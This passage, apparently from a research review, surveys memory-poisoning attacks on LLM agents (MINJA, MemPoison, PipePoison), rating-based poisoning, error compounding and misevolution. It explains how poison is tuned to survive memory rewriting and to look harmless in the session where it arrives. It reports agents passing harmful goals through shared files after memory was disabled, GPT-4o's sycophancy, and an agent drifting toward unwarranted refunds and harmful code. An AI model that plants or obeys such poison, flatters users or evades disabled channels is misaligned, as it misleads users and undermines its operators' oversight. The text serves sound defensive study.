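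Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that these conditions were idealised and repeated the attack on a health-records agent with and without clean records in its memory. When the memory was empty and the agent used GPT-4o-mini, 62 per cent of attacks succeeded, much as in the original study. Adding six clean records, two of them about the victim, reduced the rate to 6.67 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate fell from 52.94 per cent to zero.

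Sending four attack questions instead of two made no significant difference. The number of records the agent retrieved mattered much more, because a longer list has room for the poisoned records as well as the clean ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the agent retrieved three records, 20 per cent with five and 38 per cent with ten.

Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their setup differs from the original in ways that make the attack harder. Dong, Xu and colleagues sent 15 attack questions about each patient, gradually shortening the explanation in the questions. They also mostly retrieved records by comparing embeddings, whereas Sunil and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. The later results therefore don't show that MINJA fails in general.

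The two studies do agree that clean records resembling the victim's questions compete with the poisoned ones for a limited number of places among the retrieved results, as clean passages do in a document corpus. A hospital with millions of records might be hard to poison this way, as Sunil and colleagues expect, though they tested nothing near that size. A new patient or newly launched product with no records would probably still be an easy target.

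Giving each user a separate memory stops an attacker from planting false entries directly in other users' memories. Dong, Xu and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder than asking the agent questions.

### Memory systems that select and rewrite

MINJA also relies on the agent storing whole exchanges. Many memory systems instead have a language model pick out the important facts from a conversation, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how well earlier attacks survive this treatment and proposed one designed to get through it. (A different paper, from July 2026, has the same name.)

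A memory system that selects what to store can defeat an attack that depends on a trigger, such as AgentPoison, by dropping the trigger as irrelevant, storing the trigger and the false claim as separate entries, or rewording the trigger so that later questions no longer match it. It also weakens MINJA by shortening or splitting up the attack's chain of reasoning.

The researchers gave a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent 2,000 clean memories each and tried to add one poisoned entry in a single message. The table shows how often the agents followed the poisoned entry when a later question was meant to activate it, as a range across the three. A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0 are memory systems that select and rewrite what they store.

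| Attack | Stored unchanged | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

MemPoison joins the trigger and the false claim in a statement whose parts depend on each other, so the memory system tends to keep them together. The attack never succeeded on Mem0 without this statement. MemPoison also uses a trigger that looks like a name, because models usually keep names unchanged when they rewrite text. It searches for this trigger in much the same way as AgentPoison.

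Clean records don't crowd out this poisoned entry the way they did MINJA's, because the trigger makes the question less similar to them. When the researchers increased the clean memories from 1,000 to 7,000, the poisoned entry still ranked first for more than 95 per cent of triggered questions. However, the attack works only if somebody includes the trigger in a later question. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose words that the victim is likely to use.

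They also attacked HERMES through its normal chat interface, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. End-to-end success depended heavily on the model:

| Model running HERMES | Stored | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 12% |

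Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse in another of the team's tests, where the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. In that test, separate memory software decided what to save and Claude only answered questions using the results, whereas in HERMES Claude also decided what to save. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may work better when a model decides what to store than when it reads stored entries. The two tests differed in other ways, but Pulipaka and colleagues found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom stored a poison aimed at its actions but often acted on one already in its context. A developer who uses separate software to write memories may therefore lose some of the protection a careful model provides.

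Selective memory may also be a weaker barrier to older attacks than these figures suggest. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted MINJA to work through outside content and tested it on 12 combinations of agent and memory software. The adapted attack changed the agent's behaviour in 48.2 per cent of cases on average. On Mem0, it succeeded in 40 to 53 per cent of cases, against 3 to 14 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different tasks, models and versions of the attack, so neither result is a reliable estimate of what MINJA can do. Papers often report low scores for rival attacks, and those scores depend heavily on how well the researchers adapted the attacks.

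Zang and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting more directly. For four other attacks, they compared how often the agent retrieved the poison when they put the original text into memory and when the memory system processed it first. Processing lowered the retrieval rate from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. Changing the text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the write success rate from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent.

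The PipePoison attack tunes the poisoned text against all the stages together, using copies of the software that the attacker runs privately. The text changed the agent's behaviour in 73.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.35 per cent without it. On systems that differed in part from the attacker's copies, the rate was 66 to 69 per cent. The attacker never contacts the agent, so giving each user a separate memory offers no protection. But the experimenters made sure that the agent read the poisoned text, which a real attacker can't do.

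Some memory systems store facts as a graph of items and relations. Lin and colleagues describe an attack on these systems, ShadowMerge, that introduces false relations through ordinary conversations. When the system tidies its graph, it attaches the false relations to the same item as the true ones, so it is more likely to retrieve both together.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on commercial products. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that used a hidden instruction with a delayed effect to write to the memory of Google's Gemini. That October, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents.

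A Microsoft (2026) post on what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" gives the best evidence that people outside research are trying to plant entries in agents' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security team examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make an assistant remember a lasting recommendation. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

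Most of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" or something similar. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that generate such buttons, which would explain why companies in unrelated industries used such similar wording.

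This is an explicit instruction to remember, but it arrives as the user's own message, so a system that accepts memory commands only from its user would still accept it.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figure for how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Its post demonstrates one success, using an invented website. After a click on a button on the site, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. This proves that the method can alter the memory of at least one assistant, but the post doesn't show the new entry affecting a later recommendation. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft says the attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occur.

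## What a false memory does in later sessions and as memory fills

Memory software may reword a false entry, merge it with others or copy it before a later session retrieves it. MPBench checked one later session after each successful write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single piece of poison through as many as 59 later tasks.

### One poisoned tool result

The benchmark joins ordinary office tasks into 155 trajectories, with each task in its own session. The tasks come from four domains: workspace (email, calendar and files), travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences with a memory that already holds about 50 conversations.

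In the main runs, the researchers added the poison once, to the end of a tool result in the first task. It was meant to make the agent take a specific action in later tasks, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. Each later task started with a fresh context window, so the poison could reach the agent only through memory.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, all running on GPT-5.6-Luna:

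- A-MEM writes a note on each session and links related notes.
- Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of items and relations.
- Letta loads a small "core" memory into every session and searches an archive for the rest.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts.
- Memora also extracts facts, but links them to the sessions they came from.

### Persistence, propagation and reach

Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the agent, in a later task, retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed in the session where the agent first read the poison. They call it propagation when the agent later retrieves the poison from an entry written or rewritten after that session. In the shop, the note giving a 90-day refund period persists if the agent retrieves it a month later. If the agent then tells a customer "90 days" and saves that conversation, the false claim propagates when the agent retrieves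 the saved conversation in a later task. The agent can retrieve both the original entry and a copy in the same task.

To measure the effect on behaviour, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. If there are $N$ runs, run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions and the poison arrives in the first, then

$$\text{reach per task} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t=2}^{T_j} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - 1)}, \qquad \text{reach per trajectory} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbb{I}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T_j} z_{j,t} \ge 1\right].$$

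Reach per task is the share of all later tasks in which the attack worked. Reach per trajectory is the share of runs in which it worked at least once.

The researchers first tried unoptimised poison, then had a second model optimise it for each memory system. That model read a description of the system, tested its drafts on a separate set of synthetic tasks, and revised them based on whether they failed at the writing, retrieval or action stage. The table shows the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories before and after optimisation.

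| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98% | 90 → 93% | 23 → 47% | 21 → 44% | 46 → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100% | 33 → 31% | 23 → 30% | 8 → 9% | 25 → 30% |
| Letta | 99 → 96% | 65 → 72% | 24 → 64% | 15 → 46% | 17 → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77% | 57 → 72% | 14 → 29% | 8 → 21% | 15 → 40% |
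| Memora | 98 → 99% | 86 → 93% | 24 → 32% | 20 → 30% | 39 → 67% |

### Why stored poison often did nothing

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, partly because the researchers counted it as stored if any fragment kept some of its meaning. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because its fact extraction dropped the instruction.

Retrieval varied much more. A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of a session's text. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the full session it came from, and so retrieve any poison in that session. Graphiti also keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti's store held the poison word for word, but none of the returned relations mentioned it.

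Even when the agent retrieved the unoptimised poison during a task, it acted on it less than a quarter of the time. Some retrieved fragments may have lost the instruction, and an instruction to transfer money may seem out of place in an unrelated task. The model also seems to have been unlikely to follow the instruction wherever it appeared. When the agent first read the poison in the tool result, it followed the instruction immediately in only 21 to 25 per cent of runs. In every system except Mem0, it later followed the retrieved version at a similar rate.

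Optimisation worked mainly by making the retrieved text more persuasive. For A-MEM and Letta, retrieval rose by only 4 and 7 percentage points, but the agent became at least twice as likely to act on what it retrieved. With three of the systems, the optimised poison worked less often in the session where the agent first read it, and with Graphiti the success rate in that session fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Someone watching only that session would therefore have been less likely to notice the attack.

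The effect also depends on the model. When the researchers ran Letta on GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent retrieved the optimised poison in every later task but acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test that plants malicious content in memory beforehand, reports that the attack succeeds against most of the models it tests, apparently because they treat whatever they retrieve from memory as reliable.

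### Copies of the poison

Depending on the memory system, 18 to 40 per cent of the tasks that retrieved unoptimised poison retrieved at least one later copy, compared with 37 to 63 per cent for optimised poison. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries repeating an instruction can make it look like an established rule. Obeying the poison probably also leads to more copies, since the agent creates a record of what it did, which the memory system may then store.

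In the mixed-domain trajectories, the poison's influence declined over time in four of the systems. The exception was Letta, where the poison's reach per task was still around 15 per cent more than 30 tasks later, probably because Letta's core memory is part of every session.

### When memory already holds 50 conversations

These agents started with an empty memory, so the poisoned entries had few others to compete with. For the last 31 trajectories, the researchers first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations. The table compares the mixed-domain results with and without this history.

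| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Reach per task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70 → 38% | 8.2 → 4.7% | 47 → 31% |
| Graphiti | 13 → 5% | 2.7 → 1.5% | 25 → 13% |
| Letta | 56 → 8% | 14.3 → 0% | 38 → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38 → 19% | 6.4 → 2.6% | 32 → 22% |
| Memora | 74 → 44% | 8.4 → 5.3% | 60 → 45% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before but retrieved it much less. Letta's reach per task fell from the highest of the systems to zero. The researchers suspect that Letta's existing memories influenced what it promoted to the core and how it summarised new material.

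Memora's 5.3 per cent looks small, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once gets a new chance with every task. If each of $n$ later tasks carried the same independent risk $p$, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.053$ and $n = 21$, the average number of later tasks in the mixed trajectories, the formula gives 68 per cent. But the trajectories range from 4 to 59 later tasks, and applying the formula to each one separately gives an average of 59 per cent.

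The measured figure was 45 per cent because successful attacks tended to cluster in the same runs. The researchers ran each trajectory once for each of four attack aims, for 124 runs in total. Memora's published rates correspond to about 138 successful attacks in 56 of those runs, or two to three in each affected run. Clustering was much stronger for Letta in the single-domain tests with unoptimised poison, where the attack affected only 17 per cent of trajectories but succeeded in about seven tasks in each affected trajectory.

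Reach per trajectory is the more useful rate when one leaked password is enough to cause serious damage. Reach per task is more useful when losses add up, as they do for a shop that loses money on every wrong refund.

### Old, similar and conflicting entries

A full memory can crowd out correct entries as well as poisoned ones. The harm seems to depend less on the number of entries than on how they relate to the task. In the shop, for example, a hundred notes about parcels may do less harm than five notes that give different refund periods. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel-planning test that held the number of memories constant and varied their content. With embedding-based retrieval, unrelated memories lowered the agent's score for adapting to new information by 0.18, repeated history by 0.46, and conflicting entries by 0.44.

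Similar facts cause mistakes even when retrieval can't fail. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), a model given the full history correctly answered 82.1 per cent of 56 questions about competing, similar facts. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could report the latest values of facts that had changed several times. Each doubling of the number of facts lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points, and accuracy fell more slowly in larger models.

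Deleting outdated entries would help, but *MINTEval* (2026) found that one memory system, Mem-α, rarely used its delete operation. An agent may also fail to detect that an entry is out of date. This is hardest when nothing directly contradicts the old entry, which is the situation *STALE* (2026) was designed to test. For example, a customer's move abroad may make several notes about delivery and returns wrong, even if the customer mentions only the move. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites research in which even the best models detected only about 55 per cent of invalidated memories.

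Some researchers have proposed watching for an increase in the average similarity between entries as a warning sign. For $n$ entries with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, this is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) tested this on 805 saved memories from 13 methods. Neither $\rho$ nor any of 13 other statistics reliably changed before accuracy began to fall, although the main test had at most 18 usable series per statistic.

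Agents then attempted 5,000 crafting tasks. Three designs with size limits showed no collapse. A fourth design put its entire memory into every prompt, and its success rate fell to zero once that memory exceeded the model's input limit of 272,000 tokens. The rate had been only 4 to 8 per cent before that, so a gradual decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Counting tokens would have predicted this failure.

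### What repeated summaries lose

A system can summarise to stay below the input limit, but each new summary usually starts from the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can therefore only lose more information.

In Zahn and Chana (2026), *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled facts perfectly from a prompt containing 7,000 of them. The researchers then had it compress 2,000 facts into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Using the summary, the model answered 40 per cent of questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60 per cent.

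Zahn and Chana included 20 project rules in a simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries, and compacted the conversation three times. On average, 91 per cent of the rules remained after the first round, 62 per cent after the second and 46 per cent after the third. The second round reduced the text by only about half but removed nearly a third of the remaining rules. The model then broke the missing rules and gave no sign that anything had been lost.

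*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in coding agents that had to rebuild a program. The task set three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summarising prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints.

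Some of that increase may reflect which models reached a tenth summary. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The cheating that the researchers observed began before the first compaction, so the lost rules didn't cause it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They cite another study in which only about 17 per cent of constraints survived, but that study used mostly open models and simulated the compaction.

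This pattern could favour an attacker. The shop's agent might keep "customers have 90 days", which looks like information it needs, and lose "never accept policy changes from customers' letters". A summary can also drop the false memory.

Repeated rewriting can damage general lessons too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, which suggests that the repeated updates caused the decline. The model sometimes grouped puzzles that worked differently, or failed to record when a lesson applied.

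Agents with full control over their memories also got worse after an initial improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 78 per cent of a larger set of puzzles without memory, reached 80 per cent with it, then fell to 68 per cent by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent, then fell to 48 per cent.

Keeping the original records may prevent much of this loss. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will compound when a system discards the originals but stay roughly flat when it can return to them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that kept raw records of their past work often did as well as agents that turned such records into lessons. However, raw records keep growing, so the input limit eventually becomes a problem again.

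### Flooding a memory on purpose

There is less evidence on attackers who deliberately fill an agent's memory. In a case study from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider asked two agents to remember every conversation with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. Repeated attachments of about 10 megabytes also disabled the email server after ten messages, and the agent did not warn its owner. The attack used up storage, but the case study did not test whether it pushed out correct memories.

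Size limits stop memory from growing indefinitely, but they also give attackers a way to displace existing entries. One of the stable designs Gupta and colleagues tested kept only its 40 most recent entries, so 40 new ones would push out everything else. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping entries because they are recent or often used may preserve poison while discarding legitimate information. If frequent use protects an entry, an attacker who can question the agent could perhaps preserve a false one by asking about it repeatedly.

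The 50 harmless conversations in *MemoryDojo* made the poison less effective, so filling memory with random content may be a poor way to plant a false belief. The travel-planning results suggest that an attacker would do better to fill it with repeated or conflicting entries on the subject they want the agent to get wrong.

### Several agents sharing one store

Agents share memory so that what one learns can help the others. Sunil and colleagues give this reason for using one memory for all staff in their health-records agent. Shared memory also lets an attacker poison the agent that is easiest to reach and wait for another agent to retrieve the entry.

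The mixed-domain trajectories in *MemoryDojo* give a rough measure of this risk. Each task starts with a fresh context and shares only the memory, so a trajectory resembles a series of separate agents that use the same model and store. The agents carried out the attacker's aim in 11 to 38 per cent of later tasks in the domain the poison targeted. In the other domains, the rate was 3 to 6 per cent for four memory systems and zero for Graphiti.

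A task's relevance to the poison affected whether the agent acted on it more than whether the agent retrieved it. With Memora, the agent retrieved the poison in 84 per cent of tasks in the targeted domain and 71 per cent elsewhere. After retrieving it, the agent acted on it 29 per cent of the time in the targeted domain and 5 per cent elsewhere. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of poisoning in multi-agent systems, measures spread as the share of agents, excluding the attacker's, whose prompts contained at least one poisoned item. By that measure, poison could spread widely while barely changing what the agents do.

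Poison can also pass directly from agent to agent. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a jailbreak, an input that overrides a model's safety training, spread through simulated populations of up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. If each agent has one partner per round, the number of affected agents can at most double each round, so the jailbreak could in theory spread from one agent to a million in 20 rounds. All the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, so an input that worked on one would probably work on the rest. A mixture of models might slow the spread.

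Turning off shared memory may not stop agents from influencing one another. Lin and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

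## Learning from feedback and from past experience

Some systems learn from whatever seems to have worked. A developer may train a model on answers that users rated highly, and an agent may copy what it did in earlier tasks that seemed successful. Both methods can go wrong without an attacker. Users sometimes give good ratings to wrong answers, and a program can finish without an error and still do the wrong thing.

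### How a rating changes the weights

Chatbots often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The developer collects the prompts, answers and ratings, and from time to time trains the model on them, a process known as preference tuning. One method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), works with single ratings. Let $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it. KTO compares the two:

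$$r=\log p_{\text{new}}-\log p_{\text{old}}.$$

Training raises $r$ for answers with a thumbs-up, which makes the model more likely to write them, and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead widens the gap in $r$ between the better and the worse answer in a pair. Neither method checks whether an answer is true. Because all users share the same weights, one customer's ratings can affect the answers everyone gets.

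### Planting a fact through ratings

Early research on poisoned preference data assumed that the attacker had a lot of control. Rando and Tramèr (2023) used poisoned human feedback to plant a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. In work such as *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controlled both the prompt and the answer in each poisoned example. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who controls only the prompt and the rating, can also poison a model.

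The attacker first has to get the model to write the falsehood, because feedback can only reward what the model has written. Hillel and colleagues asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false one. The attack works best when the model picks each about half the time, since a model that always writes the falsehood has little left to learn. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43 per cent of trials. Adding the question that other users would ask, such as "How long do I have to send this back?", makes the model more likely to repeat the false answer in ordinary conversations.

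In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. They tried to teach it that an invented animal was real, to plant false financial news, and to make it write code that skips a standard security check. They then tested it on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, without the random-choice instruction.

| Target | Poisoned answers, multiple choice | Poisoned answers, open-ended |
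|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for training documents. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time.

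The open-ended results are much weaker evidence that a few users could plant a fact for everyone. Even with 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining when it had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. It was easier to get the model to write insecure code, probably because it already knew how to write both secure and insecure code and the ratings only had to change which one it preferred.

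The attack also seems weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues describe its effects as comparable to KTO's, but they report only 11 per cent in multiple choice (apparently a rise over the original model) and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. They simulated the rating logs and trained the models themselves. They acknowledge that they could not evaluate safeguards a company might use, such as limiting how many ratings it accepts from one account or discarding those attached to strange prompts.

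### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings have already helped make a widely used model worse, without any attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update that made the model more sycophantic added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.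 User feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial relied on the same kind of signal that had helped distort the model. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

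The update changed the model's behaviour, but OpenAI does not report that it changed any stored facts. The update's link to false knowledge is indirect, since a model trained to agree with people may also agree with their mistakes.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by following its records of similar past tasks. MINJA and AgentPoison exploit this by planting false records, but an agent's own recorded mistakes can mislead it in the same way.

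Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car in 2,000 test cases, and one identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 example records. The researchers compared four rules for adding new ones:

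| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages show the share of tasks each agent got right. Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The health-records agent's approval rule was only the model's own signal that it had finished, yet it more than doubled accuracy compared with storing everything. In the driving test, the agent did worse when it relied on a model's approval than with its original records alone.

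The strictest rule stands in for a human reviewer. Xiong and colleagues applied it by comparing each result with the answer in the dataset. A real agent wouldn't have that answer, so the last row is closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

To isolate the effect of copied errors, the researchers reran the driving test with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's past routes with correct ones. This improved performance almost at once. The gap then widened for the agents that stored every task or relied on a model's approval, as errors from earlier tasks carried over into later ones. For the agent with strict selection, the gap closed, and by about the 2,000th task it did slightly better with its own past routes than with the correct ones.

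Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. The first deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved over the previous 200 or 300 tasks. With strict selection, it shrank the driving agent's memory from 1,178 records to 467 without lowering its success rate. The second deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the resulting work was poor on average. When the work was judged against known answers, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks. When a model judged the work, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the model sometimes caused good records to be deleted.

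### A worked example of error growth

Suppose the shop's agent handles refund requests in batches, and for each request it copies one record from the previous batch. It makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time after copying a correct record and 80 per cent after copying a wrong one. Staff wrote the records for the first batch, all of them correct.

Let $w_n$ be the share of wrong decisions in batch $n$. If the agent stores every decision, then

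$$w_{n+1}=0.05(1-w_n)+0.80\,w_n=0.05+0.75\,w_n.$$

Now add a check that approves every correct decision and catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones. The share of wrong records in memory is then

$$s_n=\frac{(1-c)\,w_n}{1-c\,w_n},$$

and the next batch has an error rate of $0.05+0.75\,s_n$.

| Batch | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
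| 3 | 11.6% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 15.3% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Long run | 20.0% | 8.2% | 5.4% |

Without a check, the error rate quadruples. It then levels off because the agent still answers one request in five correctly after copying a wrong record. If it repeated the error 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, the long-run error rate would be 50 per cent.

Even the check that misses half the errors prevents most of the growth, but only because the example assumes that it misses them at random. A model that reviews its own work may approve the same kind of mistake every time, in which case the check gives no protection against that mistake.

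### When "ran without error" counts as proof

A saved procedure can preserve a mistake more firmly than a single record can. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, HERMES revises its saved skills after using them, treating every step that ran without an error as validated and building the next version around it.

In the shop, the agent might once approve a refund without checking the purchase date. The payment goes through, so the saved procedure omits the date check. Later uses add a confirmation email and a stock update after the approval. Each run seems to confirm that the procedure works, and more steps come to depend on the faulty approval. The same process would strengthen a step planted by an attacker. This conclusion comes from analyzing HERMES's design, and the MPBench tests did not cover it. They measured whether the agent saved and used planted procedures, but not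 what happened to those procedures over repeated revisions.

Software tools that agents write for themselves offer more direct evidence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could save the tool it wrote to do so. The second archive could contain a file path designed to overwrite something important, so a tool that worked on the first archive was not necessarily safe for the second. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5 per cent of the time, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool without the necessary precautions.

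Agents often respond to a failure by adding new material rather than finding the bad procedure behind the failure. *Skill-V* (2026) describes skill libraries in which agents add new skills after failures but rarely question the old ones, so the two can conflict. In selected test cases in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), agents repeated an error less often after the researchers removed or corrected the wrong lesson that led to it.

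Deleting a wrong rule may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a wrong rule shapes how an agent carries out a task, and the agent later derives the same rule from its record of that task, even after someone has deleted the original. The paper reports statistical associations between older and newer rules that fit this explanation but don't prove that one caused the other.

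Their more practical result is that, in all four comparisons, agents did better when they discarded the guidance they wrote for each task afterwards than when they kept it. With Llama-4-Scout as the model, agents succeeded on 54.7 per cent of simulated household tasks when they discarded their guidance and 26.7 per cent when they kept it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, with success rates of 96.0 and 92.7 per cent.

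### Drift in agents that improve themselves

An agent that changes its own memory, tools or working methods to improve at its tasks may become less safe as a side effect, which Shao and colleagues call misevolution. They had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4 per cent with its strategies in the prompt. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

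The team also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A single episode seems to have caused the change, though ten queries in one simulation are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

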